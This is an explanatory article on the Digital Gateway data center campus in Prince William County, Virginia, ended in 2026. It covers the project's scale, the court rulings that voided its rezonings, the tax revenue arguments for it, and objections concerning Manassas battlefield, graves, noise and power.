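# The end of the Digital Gateway data center campus in Virginia

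## What was planned, and how it ended

On July 2, 2026, the data center company QTS withdrew its appeal to the Supreme Court of Virginia. That ended the Digital Gateway, a plan for as many as 37 data centers on about 2,100 acres of largely rural land beside Manassas National Battlefield Park, in Prince William County, Virginia. The county's elected Board of County Supervisors, which decides on zoning, had approved the project in December 2023. Courts then voided the approval because the county had not advertised the deciding hearing as the law required, and by the summer of 2026 only QTS was still contesting the rulings. QTS said it would wind the project down, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026).

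A data center is a building full of servers, the computers that store data and run software for websites, cloud services and AI systems, along with the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. A data center campus groups several of these buildings on one site, where they can share substations, roads and fiber-optic lines. Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, and demand for AI and cloud computing has driven their construction, as Reuters noted in *Blackstone's QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026).

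### The companies and the site

QTS and Compass Datacenters planned to build the Digital Gateway as two adjoining campuses of more than 800 acres each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Giant Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error* (2026). Blackstone, which owns QTS, and Brookfield Asset Management, which backs Compass, are two of the world's largest asset managers. Neither developer's name appears among the parties in the court rulings. QTS applied for its zoning through two companies, GW Acquisition Co. and GW Acquisition Co. I, and the applicant for Compass's land was H&H Capital Acquisitions.

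The land lies in Gainesville along Pageland Lane, which runs south from Sudley Road (Route 234) to Route 29. Parts of the corridor border Conway Robinson Memorial State Forest and the battlefield park, the site of two major Civil War battles. Prince William County's zoning map shows QTS's northern section on both sides of Pageland Lane just south of Sudley Road, followed by Compass's land and then QTS's southern section.

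The idea began in late 2020, when landowners and homeowners who wanted to sell to data center developers approached members of the board, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future* (2026). Mary Ann Ghadban, who owned property on Pageland Lane, was an early champion. The first version was much smaller than the one that became famous. Data Center Dynamics described it as an 800-acre development made up of 30 parcels with 15 owners.

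The project grew partly because the board asked for a wider study. In July 2021 the board agreed to consider the landowners' request but told county staff to examine the whole corridor from Route 29 to Sudley Road, so they could review traffic, land use and environmental effects together. The original request covered 27 parcels. The enlarged study area covered 194 parcels and 2,139 acres, according to Prince William County's *PW Digital Gateway* (2026). By the time the board voted on the idea in November 2022, homeowners had organized to combine more than 200 properties into one business park, as Data Center Frontier reported in *PW Digital Gateway Advances as Prince William Supervisors Back Massive Project*.

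Many of these owners had contracts to sell but had not yet sold. Ghadban and several neighbors later sued QTS in federal court to get out of their contracts, alleging that the company had completed its purchase from only one family. QTS sued in turn to enforce the contracts, Quartz (2026) reported.

### Why Northern Virginia

Prince William borders Loudoun County, the largest data center market in the world, and much of the interest in Pageland Lane spilled over from there. In the late 1990s the telecommunications companies UUNET and America Online moved their headquarters to Ashburn, in Loudoun. America Online laid a huge fiber-optic network around its campus, and power was cheap and plentiful, according to NOTUS's *How Northern Virginia Became 'Data Center Alley'*.

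Other companies came for the cables. In 1998 a start-up called Equinix built what was probably the region's first data center, to hold data for America Online and other firms, which was then a new kind of business. After the dot-com crash Loudoun marketed its empty buildings to internet companies, and Amazon opened its first data center in the region in 2006 (Route Fifty, *How did this state become the data center capital of the world?*, 2025). The housing crash of 2008 gave the county government its own reason to pursue the industry. Buddy Rizer, Loudoun's economic development director, told NOTUS that the county lost a third of its tax base "almost overnight" and needed more commercial property to tax.

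The region now has more than 150 hyperscale facilities, the very large data centers that serve the biggest cloud companies. Most are in Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax counties.

Prince William had also courted the industry. In 2016 it created the Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District to steer data centers toward land with suitable power lines and other infrastructure already in place. Amazon, QTS and others built there. By 2022, however, only a handful of properties in the district could hold a campus of the size developers had begun to want, and limits on the local power grid were delaying construction in Loudoun. Data Center Frontier reported that these constraints led builders to look outside the district. They would have to ask the county to rezone land there, including along Pageland Lane.

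### The two approvals

The Digital Gateway needed two kinds of decisions from the board, and the difference between them explains what the courts undid and what they left in place.

A Virginia county keeps a comprehensive plan, a long-term guide to how it wants its land used. On November 1, 2022, the board amended the plan to favor data centers in the Pageland Lane corridor, where it had previously favored farms, large residential lots and the protection of natural areas. Developers could now expect the county to view data center applications more favorably, but the amendment did not give anyone the right to build.

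That right comes from a rezoning, an ordinance that changes what an owner may build on particular land. The Digital Gateway needed three rezonings, one for Compass and two for QTS, and the board approved them together in December 2023.

Rezonings in Virginia usually come with proffers, which are conditions that the developer offers and that become binding when the board approves the rezoning. In all three Digital Gateway rezonings, the developers promised to keep noise at the edge of the nearest residential land to 60 decibels by day, about the level of ordinary conversation, and 55 at night. The limits did not cover construction or the emergency generators that would run during a power cut. QTS also offered to follow specific building footprints, site layouts and elevations, according to the proffer packet that Prince William County (2023) published two days before the hearing.

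Opponents sued over both the plan amendment and the rezonings. They lost the case against the amendment, which is still in force, but won the case against the rezonings. The land has gone back to its earlier zoning, though not on the day QTS gave up, because the appeal ruling was on hold until a further court order on July 29, 2026. County staff could redraw the zoning maps only after that order. Prince William County has told owners that anyone who wants to build data centers on Pageland Lane now would have to file a new application and go through new public hearings.

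### How large it was

The most reliable figures for the project's size come from the three ordinances. Judge Stuart Raphael (2026) set out the figures as follows in *Board of County Supervisors v. Oak Valley Homeowners Association*, the appeal ruling that confirmed the rezonings were void.

| Rezoning | Developer | Acres | Floor area allowed (million sq ft) | Height limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass | Compass | 884 | 11.5 | 85 feet in most areas |
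| Digital Gateway North | QTS | 534 | 7.0 | 83 feet |
| Digital Gateway South | QTS | 342 | 3.7 | 60 feet |
| Total | | 1,760 | 22.2 | |

In 2022, all the data centers operating in Prince William County totaled about 5.5 million square feet, according to PFM's *Data Center Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2022), a consultant's study for the county. The Digital Gateway alone would have added four times as much. The number of buildings would have risen less steeply because the new ones were to be much larger. The county had 44 completed data center buildings at the start of 2024, according to Prince William County's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025), and the Digital Gateway would have added up to 37.

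QTS's two rezonings covered 876 acres and 10.7 million square feet, roughly half of the campus's land and slightly less than half of its floor area. News coverage in July 2026 often left this unclear. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Blackstone-owned QTS abandons planned world's largest data center campus* suggests that QTS was responsible for the whole campus, although the article explains that its share was a little over 800 acres. QTS's *About the Project*, a web page for local residents, described the company's development as "an anchor" for the Digital Gateway. Compass had dropped its half in April, and QTS dropped the remaining half in July.

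Published figures for the whole project vary widely, mostly because they refer to different things. The often-cited 2,100 acres is the rounded area of the plan amendment, which covered 2,139 acres. The rezonings covered about 380 acres less. According to Tom's Hardware, the rest of the corridor consisted of roads, environmental buffers and individual homeowners' parcels.

Sources differ on the floor area. The figure of 22 million square feet is the total allowed by the three ordinances. Virginia Business gave "as many as 23 million", which is about the sum of the figures in Quartz (up to 11.55 million for Compass and around 11.3 million for QTS). The QTS figure is about 600,000 square feet more than its two ordinances allowed, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

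The largest figure, 27 million square feet or more, is a 2022 estimate of what the whole corridor might hold under the plan amendment, made before the board had rezoned any of it. Data Center Dynamics reported "more than 27 million square feet" when Compass first filed its plans. Another Data Center Dynamics article gives 7.6 million and says this would exceed all the data centers in Loudoun. The article almost certainly dropped a digit from 27.6 million, since Loudoun officials were already counting more than 25 million square feet at about that time, according to PW Perspective.

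The developers' own plans also grew between their first applications and the final vote. In 2022 Compass asked for 10.5 million square feet and QTS for 7.9 million, or 18.4 million in all, according to Data Center Frontier's *The New MegaCampuses* (2022). Some of the later increase came from extra land, but QTS's southern section stayed at 342 acres while its planned floor area rose about 40 percent, from 2.6 million to 3.7 million square feet.

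### Whether it would have been the world's largest

The claim that this was the largest data center campus in the world spread after the December 2023 vote, with headlines such as Bisnow's *Plan For World's Largest Data Center Hub Approved After 27-Hour Hearing*. Bisnow reported that the Digital Gateway would have 34 buildings and a capacity of more than 1.7 gigawatts (a gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor), nearly as much as companies had built or were building in all of neighboring Loudoun County.

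The claim has decent support if size is measured by floor area. In Rich Miller's November 2022 survey of the biggest campuses, published by Data Center Frontier, Compass's and QTS's plans were the two largest among campuses with published building plans, followed by Digital Realty's 7.5 million square feet beside Dulles Airport. Outside that group, media reports gave 10.7 million square feet for a China Telecom site in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, though Miller warned that Chinese figures were hard to verify. At 22.2 million square feet, the Digital Gateway would have been about twice the size of the Hohhot site.

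But that treats two companies' neighboring campuses as one. Compass's 11.5 million square feet is slightly more than the Hohhot figure, and QTS's 10.7 million equals it. Miller also declined to call his list a ranking, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon did not disclose the size of their sites. A Google executive had described the company's campus in Council Bluffs, Iowa, as the largest in the world.

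The Digital Gateway compares less well on power. A campus in Frederick County, Maryland, also on 2,100 acres, has permission for 17.4 million square feet and has 2.4 gigawatts under development, according to *Hyperscale Data Center Campus*, a page by its lead developer, Catellus. That is less floor space than the Digital Gateway but more power than Bisnow's figure of 1.7 gigawatts, although opponents later estimated the Digital Gateway's power at well above 1.7 gigawatts. Some outlets were more careful. The Washington Examiner, in *Massive Virginia data center development drives debate about price of technological advancement* (2025), called the Digital Gateway one of the largest in the world, and the published figures support that wherever the boundaries between campuses are drawn.

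### Timeline

- Late 2020: Landowners around Pageland Lane approach board members about selling to data center developers.
- November 1, 2022: The board adopts the plan amendment by five votes to two, after a meeting of more than 13 hours.
- December 13, 2023: The board approves the three rezonings by four votes to three, with one abstention, 27 hours after the meeting began.
- August 2025: Judge Kimberly Irving of the Prince William Circuit Court rules that all three rezonings are void.
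- March 31, 2026: The Court of Appeals of Virginia unanimously upholds that result.
- July 2, 2026: QTS withdraws its appeal to the Supreme Court of Virginia and terminates the project.

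## The case for building it

The main argument for the Digital Gateway was tax revenue. Ann Wheeler, who chaired the board when it approved the project, wanted the county to rely less on taxes from homeowners. In an interview summarized by All Virginia News, Wheeler recalled that getting 30 percent of the tax base from commercial property had seemed a "moonshot" as recently as 2019.

State law limits which taxes a Virginia county can levy, and most of the revenue comes from property taxes. In its fiscal 2021 budget, Prince William County expected real estate taxes to supply 66 percent of its general fund, which pays for most county services, and taxes on vehicles and business equipment to supply another 20 percent, according to PFM. The county had about 489,000 residents and 90,000 public school students in 2021, and more people commuted out than in. Taxes on homes therefore paid much of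 the cost of the schools.

Data centers looked like a good source of revenue for Prince William County. Their buildings and machines are very expensive, so they pay a lot of property tax. They also need few county services, because they have few employees, who add few children to county schools, and usually have their own security and fire suppression systems. PFM estimated that in 2022 the industry would bring the county $13.41 for every dollar the county spent serving it.

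Supporters could also point to neighboring Loudoun County. "We're a county that tries to keep up with the Joneses," Wheeler told Virginia Business. The Prince William Chamber of Commerce wrote in Potomac Local News (2024) that Loudoun had received about $2.3 billion in taxes from data centers between 2018 and 2022. Prince William's data center revenue passed $100 million only in 2023, a year in which Loudoun expected more than $500 million, according to WTOP's *Prince William data center revenue hits $100M mark* (2023).

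### How the county taxes a data center

A Virginia county taxes a data center in two main ways. It taxes the real estate, which includes the land, the building and built-in equipment such as generators, chillers and substations. It also taxes the computers inside, as business property. (The state's sales tax exemption for data centers does not affect either of these taxes.)

Computers lose value quickly, so Prince William County taxes them on a shrinking share of their original cost. The share starts at 50 percent for machines bought the year before and falls to 5 percent once they are five years old, according to the county's *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2026).

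In April 2026, the board set the current tax rates at $0.865 per $100 of value for real estate and $4.50 per $100 for computers, according to Prince William County's *Board of County Supervisors Adopts FY2027 Budget and Reduces Real Estate Tax*. For example, an owner might fill a building worth $400 million, about the average for the county's fully equipped data centers, with $400 million of new computers.

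| | Taxable value | Rate per $100 | Yearly tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | $400 million | $0.865 | $3.5 million |
| Computers in their first taxable year | $200 million | $4.50 | $9.0 million |
| The same computers at five years old | $20 million | $4.50 | $0.9 million |

The owner would pay about $12.5 million in tax in the first year. If the owner never replaced any equipment and the building kept its value, the annual bill would fall to about $4.4 million. But companies replace equipment in stages, and in 2025 the taxable value of all data center equipment in the county was about 28 percent of its purchase price. At that ratio, the owner would pay about $8.5 million a year.

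Until 2019 the tax rate on computers was $1.25, a third of the $3.70 rate on other business equipment. When an earlier board chair proposed raising it to $3.70 in one step, PFM, the county's consultant, advised that the increase would probably hurt the industry's growth. The board instead raised the rate gradually, reaching $3.70 in 2024, and companies kept building. The county evidently had more room to tax data centers than PFM had thought.

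### What the campus was supposed to bring in

The revenue figure supporters quoted most often, $400 million a year, came from Tim LeClerc, the county's deputy finance director. In early 2022, he estimated that the campus would eventually generate $400.5 million in local taxes each year. The landowners behind the proposal had estimated $700 million.

LeClerc used the tax rates of the time to forecast tax revenue of $9.8 million in the first year of operation, $204 million in year 10 and $336.8 million in year 15, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Fairfax County officials ask Prince William County to reconsider PW Digital Gateway*.

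| Who made the forecast | Investment | Yearly local tax revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowners | Up to $30 billion | $700 million | Completed campus |
| County staff, 2022 | $24.7 billion | $400.5 million | Completed campus, about 20 years out, at 2022 tax rates |
| Supporters, around the 2023 vote | Not given | $500 million | Within 15 to 20 years |

The investment figures in the first two rows come from Data Center Frontier's *Neighbor vs. Neighbor*. All Virginia News gave a lower and much wider range, $5 billion to $20 billion. When QTS ended the project in 2026, it cited only "tens of billions" in investment and substantial local tax revenue.

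Supporters said the campus's revenue would ease the tax burden on homeowners and fund schools. *PW Digital Gateway will lower tax burden on homeowners, fund schools*, a supporter's 2022 op-ed in Potomac Local News, made both promises and added that more than $4 billion of the investment would come in the first five years. The promise to schools had a firm basis, since the county has agreed to give the school system 57.23 percent of its general revenue. That share of $400 million a year would be about $229 million.

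None of these forecasts exactly matched what the board approved. The three rezonings allowed about a fifth less floor area than the 27.6 million square feet in the plan LeClerc studied. If revenue shrank in proportion, his forecast would drop to about $320 million a year. But the county has since roughly tripled its tax rate on computers, which would raise it.

### The landowners

Landowners who wanted to sell argued that Pageland Lane was no longer the countryside that opponents wanted to protect. "PAGELAND IS NO LONGER RURAL," they wrote in a statement quoted by Data Center Frontier, citing the transmission lines, nearby industrial development, a planned bypass and the trucks traveling to and from Loudoun. They saw no good reason to stop owners from selling land in an area that had already changed.

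Mary Ann Ghadban was well placed to organize them because she owned land on the road and was a land broker and commercial real estate consultant. Prince William County's *Planning Corrections Report* (2022) lists her as the applicant for the plan amendment. Data Center Dynamics' *Prince William County residents look to sell land outside Gainesville* reports that she decided to sell because she was dismayed at data centers spreading into the area.

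She had started work on the idea by the summer of 2020. That July, a consultant, Phillip Sandino, drafted a report for her and another broker, Coleman Rector, on whether the land would suit data centers. The landowners later sent the report to the Prince William County Planning Commission, and it appears in the county's *Applicant Response Planning Commission Questions Letter* (2022).

Sandino proposed a first phase of 430 acres, which he thought could hold 7 million square feet of buildings. High-voltage lines owned by Dominion Energy, the region's main electric utility, already ran through and beside this land. He concluded that the first phase would need "no new overhead power lines" in the county, only on-site substations and underground cables. He also counted 20 options for fiber-optic connections.

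The power lines became a stronger selling point in 2022, when Dominion warned that it might not be able to supply new data centers in part of Loudoun. The region had enough electricity, but not enough transmission lines to deliver it. Land beside existing lines therefore looked valuable. Ghadban told NBC Washington that the lines made the location right for a data center development.

This argument fit the original proposal better than the one the board approved. Sandino's promise about overhead lines covered 430 acres and 7 million square feet, and the final campus was more than three times that size. A line crossing a property also may not have spare capacity. Opponents later said the plans for the full campus included 14 substations and several new 500-kilovolt lines.

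Owners outside Ghadban's original group had a strong reason to join as the plan grew, because those left out could end up living beside a data center campus without being paid for their land. The offers were probably large, although the best public figures cover the whole county. According to Prince William County, data center land there sold for $1.2 million to $3.1 million an acre in tax year 2024, and $2.3 million to $3.8 million in 2025. Even at the lowest of these prices, ten acres would have sold for more than $11 million.

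Rezoning could also raise an owner's taxes before any sale went through, because the county values land according to what its zoning allows. The county first assessed land in the Digital Gateway at $1.5 million an acre, then cut that to $329,000, according to Potomac Local News' *Complaints spark 2nd review of PW Digital Gateway area property values* (2024). The county valued the homes that developers planned to tear down at $100 each. At the 2025 tax rate, the owner of ten acres could have owed about $136,000 a year under the first assessment and about $30,000 under the second.

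### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

QTS said the project would have created thousands of jobs. Supporters had earlier put the number of construction jobs at 30,000, according to Virginia Business. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how long each job would have lasted. The whole county had about 140,000 jobs in 2021, so 30,000 people would probably not have been building the campus at the same time. The figure more likely adds up jobs over many years of construction.

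The number of permanent jobs would have been much smaller. When the county passed 3 million square feet of data center space, it counted about 800 permanent jobs and more than $5 billion of investment, according to Mission Critical's *Prince William County Surpasses 3 Million Square Feet Of Data Center Space*. Scaling up by floor area gives about 5,900 jobs for the Digital Gateway, and scaling by the county's investment forecast gives about 4,000. Both estimates are probably high, since larger buildings tend to need fewer workers for their size. Still, QTS's claim of "thousands" of jobs is believable for the whole campus, even without counting construction workers.

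These would have been good jobs. PFM put average pay in the industry at over $100,000. It also found that no data center company was among the county's ten largest employers, which included Walmart, Target and a Wegmans supermarket.

Deshundra Jefferson, who succeeded Wheeler as chair, argued in an article in Prince William Conservation Alliance's *Data center plans promises are built on false premises* (2024) that most data center jobs last only through construction and that many go to contractors from other states. The industry usually replies that data centers support work elsewhere. According to the Northern Virginia Technology Council's *Virginia data centers drive $40 billion in statewide economic impact*, a study for the trade group found that each permanent data center job supports more than two others in the state. The study's sponsors included Dominion, Prince William's own economic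 development office and a data center developer. Even if the figure is right, many of those additional jobs could be outside Prince William.

The job claims are in some tension with the tax argument. Data centers are profitable for the county partly because they employ few people. A campus with a large permanent workforce would have brought more students and more demand for services.

### How well the tax argument holds up

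Since the board began considering the Digital Gateway, the county's data center revenue has grown sharply without it. Wheeler said the county projected about $65 million for fiscal 2020, her first budget, and about $550 million for fiscal 2027. Potomac Local News gives figures of about $52 million for 2020 and $549.7 million for 2027.

The lower starting figure fits Prince William County's records better. The county collects most of a calendar year's taxes in the fiscal year that starts that July, and its *Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report 2024* (2025) shows $53.2 million for tax year 2019 and $65.4 million for 2020. Wheeler's number matches the following year. From either starting figure, revenue grew at least eightfold.

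The Digital Gateway's land contributed a little, because the county taxed it at higher values after the rezonings. At $329,000 an acre, the 1,760 rezoned acres would have brought in about $5 million a year. Nearly all the rest came from data centers elsewhere in the county and from higher tax rates. Of the $127 million increase in tax year 2024, about $52 million came from the higher rate on computers.

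By 2026 the county had achieved much of what Wheeler wanted. Data centers made up 60 percent of the value of its commercial property, not counting apartments, and supplied about 28 percent of the tax revenue in its general fund. In April the board cut the real estate tax rate, lowering the average homeowner's bill by $56. At the same meeting it raised the tax rate on computers and restored $31 million that the schools had been set to lose, as reported in WTOP's *Prince William supervisors vote to restore full funding to county schools* (2026).

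The campus would have added little to the county's data center revenue in its early years. LeClerc forecast $9.8 million for the first year of operation, while the county's data center revenue rose by $172 million in tax year 2025 alone.

In the long run, the campus could have added a great deal of tax revenue, probably more than LeClerc predicted. His forecast was about $14.50 per square foot. In 2025 the county collected roughly $33 per square foot of completed data center space, excluding the estimated tax on vacant land and substations. At that rate, 22.2 million square feet would bring in about $740 million a year, which is close to the landowners' original claim. This assumes that QTS and Compass would have built everything the zoning allowed, filled it with as much equipment as other data centers have, and faced tax rates as high as those of 2025. The county would not have received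 the full amount until the 2040s.

Supporters can also reply that the county needs somewhere for the industry to grow. At the end of 2025, 17 data center buildings totaling 4.5 million square feet were under construction, so growth will continue for some time. But the county's supply of vacant data center land had begun to shrink, and that supply probably included most of the land along Pageland Lane. Without that land, revenue may level off sooner.

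#### What the county would have spent

LeClerc's forecast covered only revenue. John Lyver, a NASA scientist who lived in the nearby retirement community of Heritage Hunt, tried to estimate the county's costs. He counted roads, a fire station, parks, borrowing costs and $530 million for water and sewer upgrades. He concluded that the county would spend about $2 billion and would not see a positive yearly return until 2051, when it would net $45.2 million, according to Bristow Beat's *Financial Study Predicts Prince William Digital Gateway Won't Provide Positive Tax Revenue*.

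Lyver was right that the county had not worked out these costs. LeClerc told him that attempting a more precise estimate would be an "exercise in futility" because there was too little information. PFM's ratio of $13.41 to $1 does not supply the missing figures either, because PFM estimated the cost of the existing industry and not what one enormous new campus would need. It based that estimate mostly on the industry's number of employees, which makes almost any data center look cheap, and it left out harms to neighbors such as noise because it could not put a price on them.

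But Lyver's conclusion looks too pessimistic. His total included the county's cost of buying 372.6 acres of protected land at data center prices, a purchase it didn't have to make. He also assumed that taxpayers would pay for much of the infrastructure, but PFM found that data centers pay for many of the services they need.

The timing is also hard to reconcile with LeClerc's forecast. If revenue had risen steadily between the years he gave, the county would have collected $2 billion by about year 14, or year 15 for the smaller campus that the board approved. That leaves out interest and running costs, so the real break-even point would have been later. Bristow Beat calls the $2 billion the project's cost in one place and the county's net loss, a much worse result, in another. The campus would probably have paid for itself eventually, but it might well have cost the county money through much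 of its first decade.

#### How reliable the revenue would have been

Tax revenue from computers depends on companies continuing to buy new ones. If they delay purchases for a few years, the taxable value of what they already own falls quickly. Jefferson pointed to Loudoun, where an unexpected drop in data center revenue caused a $60 million budget shortfall.

Supporters can reasonably answer that Loudoun's shortfall, though painful, was only about an eighth of the $460 million a year that the county averaged from data centers between 2018 and 2022. Nearly half of Prince William's data center revenue now comes from real estate, which holds its value better than computers do. Companies are keeping their servers longer, about five or six years instead of three or four, and county finance staff think this makes the tax base steadier. The board can also raise rates, as it has every year since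 2020.

Rates can rise only so far, however, because companies can build their next data center in another county. The finance staff also warn that relying so heavily on one industry exposes the budget to that industry's investment cycles, and that construction delays and gradual equipment installation make revenue harder to predict.

The Digital Gateway would have increased that exposure. If the county had received the full $400 million on top of what it expects for fiscal 2027, data centers would have supplied about 40 percent of the general fund's tax revenue. Homeowners would have paid a smaller share, as Wheeler intended, but a downturn in the data center industry would have hurt the budget more.

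## The case against building it

Opponents thought the tax revenue was not worth the harm the campus would do to the battlefield, the neighbors, the power grid and the water supply. Neither company ever built a data center on the site, so almost all of these harms were forecasts. Some rested on facts anyone could check, such as how much core battlefield or forest the land contained. The predictions about wells and home prices had much weaker evidence.

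Homeowners and preservation groups fought the project together in court. InsideNoVa reported that the Coalition to Protect Prince William County, a local group opposed to data centers, paid for a lawsuit by nearby residents, which the nonprofit American Battlefield Trust joined. The Oak Valley Homeowners Association, which represents a neighborhood beside the site, brought a second suit with other landowners. The coalition, the Piedmont Environmental Council, the National Parks Conservation Association, the National Trust for Historic Preservation and two other groups later filed a brief supporting the second suit. In it, they warned of the "irreversible and irreparable desecration of hallowed ground," according to National Parks Traveler.

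### The battlefield

The two battles at Manassas, in 1861 and 1862, together caused nearly 27,000 casualties. The national park does not include all the land where they were fought. The federal American Battlefield Protection Program maps a core area for each battle, where the fighting happened, and a larger study area, which also includes land the armies used to approach and maneuver.

In December 2021 the park's superintendent, Brandon Bies, told the county that the proposed corridor contained more than 100 acres of core area. Another 10 acres lay inside the boundary Congress had set for the park, according to National Parks Traveler. The core area made up about 5 percent of the corridor. The study area covered much more of it, including Compass's 884 acres, according to the staff report in Prince William County Planning Commission's *Rezoning #REZ2022-00036, Compass Datacenters Prince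 William County Campus 1* (2023).

Bies called the plan "the single greatest threat" to the park in nearly three decades, as quoted in George Wright Society's *Manassas NB chief*. His successors also objected, though not always as strongly. James Bailey, acting superintendent in early 2023, criticized the height of the buildings planned closest to the park, the Prince William Times reported. Kristopher Butcher, who followed him, warned of "wholesale destruction" of historic landscapes but did not oppose the project outright, according to George Wright Society's *Development could bring "wholesale destruction" to landscapes around Manassas NBP*. Butcher asked for more research and measures to limit the damage. In its comments on Compass's application, the National Park Service concluded that the rezoning would harm the battlefield and that Compass had not offered enough to make up for it.

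#### What visitors would have seen

The developers replied that visitors would hardly notice the campus. Compass's consultants used balloons and camera drones to work out where the rooflines would be, then checked the view from 14 places in the park. They found that buildings would be visible from only one, about 4,000 feet away. From there, the buildings would stay below the tree line, though they would be easier to see in winter. The consultants simulated 90-foot buildings on land where Compass promised to build no higher than 60 feet.

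In *Digital Gateway*, QTS's lawyer Antonio Calabrese (2023) wrote that the company's own study showed "virtually no viewshed impact" on the park. QTS limited buildings in its southern section to 60 feet and capped their height above sea level, so it could not gain height by building on raised ground. It reserved the part of its land nearest the park for electrical equipment, according to Prince William County Planning Commission's *Rezoning #REZ2022-00033, Digital Gateway South* (2023). Farther north, the limits were 83 feet for QTS and 85 feet for most of Compass's land.

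These studies are good evidence that the buildings would not have dominated the view from the park, but they are a less reliable guide to the finished campus. Compass had not committed to the building positions its consultants used, and its August 2023 proffers would have let the county's planning director approve heights of up to 100 feet on its northern land. Nobody had settled where the new transmission lines would go. Towers for the largest lines are often well over 100 feet tall, so they could have been more visible than the data centers.

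Screening the buildings with trees also would not have preserved the land underneath them, which some opponents considered historic in itself. David Duncan, the American Battlefield Trust's president, objected to any construction on core battlefield land.

#### Graves and other historic sites

The campus might also have disturbed soldiers' graves. Confederate troops camped at Pageland, a large farm that included part of Compass's land, after the first battle in 1861. County staff and Historical Commission members concluded from preliminary research that soldiers who died there were buried on the farm or at its hospital, probably in separate, deep graves. The American Battlefield Trust argued in *Data Center Developer Appeals Digital Gateway Ruling* that the campus threatened these unmarked burials.

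Calabrese answered that QTS and Compass had dug more than 19,000 test pits and found no human remains. That was an unusually large survey for a project still seeking a rezoning, but it is weak evidence that the site has no graves. Compass's archaeologists dug their pits 50 feet apart, or one for every 2,500 square feet. A grave takes up about 20 square feet, so pits that far apart would miss most graves, and a shallow pit could miss a deep burial even when dug directly above it.

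Other searches did find possible graves. When Compass's archaeologists dug trenches around the fenced Haislip Cemetery, they found six possible burials outside the fence and enlarged the cemetery's boundary to include them. QTS later agreed to hire a Civil War historian to look for likely burial sites before construction and to have archaeologists monitor the work. These steps would have lowered the risk, but workers might still have found some graves only once they were digging.

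After the Civil War, from 1870 to 1930, about 15 households of formerly enslaved families lived along Thornton Drive, and about 22 more households lived in a nearby settlement called Marble Hill or Flat Iron. The community successfully petitioned for its own school. The Park Service said the developers had not properly assessed places connected with such communities. Compass offered to give the county the school site and part of the settlement as a public park, along with $175,000 for a memorial there.

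Compass's archaeologists identified 19 sites and recommended further study of 10. County staff wanted Compass to do that study before the rezoning, while it could still move buildings to protect anything important. Compass proposed to do it afterward, which Calabrese described as normal practice for rezonings.

### Noise

Data centers make noise because their cooling equipment runs day and night. The developers' limits of 60 decibels by day and 55 at night did not apply to construction or emergency generators.

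Most people hear an increase of 10 decibels as roughly a doubling in loudness. In their presentation to the board, the developers put woodland at about 15 decibels. By that figure, a neighbor in the woods could have heard noise about 16 times as loud as before at night and more than 20 times as loud by day. Judge Raphael concluded from the same presentation that neighbors faced a "multifold increase" in noise.

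The real increase in noise would probably have been smaller. Fifteen decibels is extremely quiet, even for the countryside, where 25 to 35 at night is more typical. Noise at the nighttime limit would have sounded five or six times as loud as a background of 30 decibels. The actual background level is unknown because the trial record contained no measurements of average noise levels at the neighbors' homes. Several neighbors testified that it was very quiet there.

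The limits were also maximums, and the campus might have stayed below them. But it is not clear that they would have protected every house. Raphael wrote in one place that the developers would measure noise at the edge of land zoned for residential use, and in another that they would measure it at neighboring residences. Many of the surrounding homes stood on land zoned for agriculture, so the limits might not have covered them under the first method.

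Neighbors worried about the noise and the years of construction. Cameron Rohrer lived 130 feet from Compass's land, and his wife taught their six children at home. Gabrielle Pyle feared that the noise would keep her autistic son out of the family's pool, one of his few pleasures. Jose Medina kept two polo horses that he said were very sensitive to sound. Michael Donegan, who had run data centers for the Army, expected 10 to 15 years of construction before the permanent noise began. The developers proposed allowing outdoor construction until 9 p.m. six days a week.

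Compass promised a sound study before each building permit and a second study one month after the county allowed the building to open. QTS made a similar promise, and Calabrese said the later study would have to show that any noise controls worked. The timing was a weakness because data center companies often install equipment gradually, so a building might be much quieter after one month than it would be when full.

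The county was also in a poor position to judge these promises. Its staff told the board they had no in-house noise expert and would have needed an outside consultant. Bob Weir, the supervisor for the Gainesville district, apologized at the hearing to Oak Valley and other nearby neighborhoods because nobody had studied how noise or the changed view would affect them. Noise was very likely to increase, but nobody knew by how much at any particular house.

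### Power

Julie Bolthouse, the Piedmont Environmental Council's director of land use, put the Digital Gateway's electricity demand at 3 to 6 gigawatts, according to All Virginia News. Running constantly at that level, the campus would have used 26 to 53 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), equal to between a fifth and two-fifths of the roughly 130 terawatt-hours that all of Virginia used in 2023.

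Other estimates were lower. Bisnow estimated more than 1.7 gigawatts at the time of the 2023 vote. The American Battlefield Trust said the campus would use enough energy for over 2 million homes, which works out to about 2.4 gigawatts if each home uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year.

| Estimate | Power (GW) | Yearly energy at constant full power (TWh) | Watts per square foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisnow | 1.7 | 15 | 77 |
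| American Battlefield Trust | 2.4 | 21 | 108 |
| Piedmont Environmental Council, low | 3 | 26 | 135 |
| Piedmont Environmental Council, high | 6 | 53 | 270 |

The last column divides each estimate by the 22.2 million square feet that the rezonings allowed. The results make the lower end of Bolthouse's range look reasonable. The Frederick County campus in Maryland comes to about 138 watts per square foot by the same measure, and at that density the Digital Gateway would have needed about 3.1 gigawatts.

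Six gigawatts would have required almost twice that density. This is possible, since AI computers use more power than older equipment in the same space, but Bolthouse did not publish a method for the estimate. The yearly totals are also upper limits, because data centers do not run at full power all the time.

#### Substations and transmission lines

The equipment needed to deliver the power was a more immediate problem for people living nearby than the total amount of power. Bolthouse and the American Battlefield Trust counted 14 substations. Compass's application accounted for six of them, which would leave eight for QTS.

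The transmission line routes were much less certain. Compass had submitted a map of possible routes but later withdrew it. According to county staff, the earlier information showed a high-voltage line crossing the Manuel Cemetery, where archaeologists had identified two graves. Without a map, staff could not tell which views, forests or historic sites the lines would affect.

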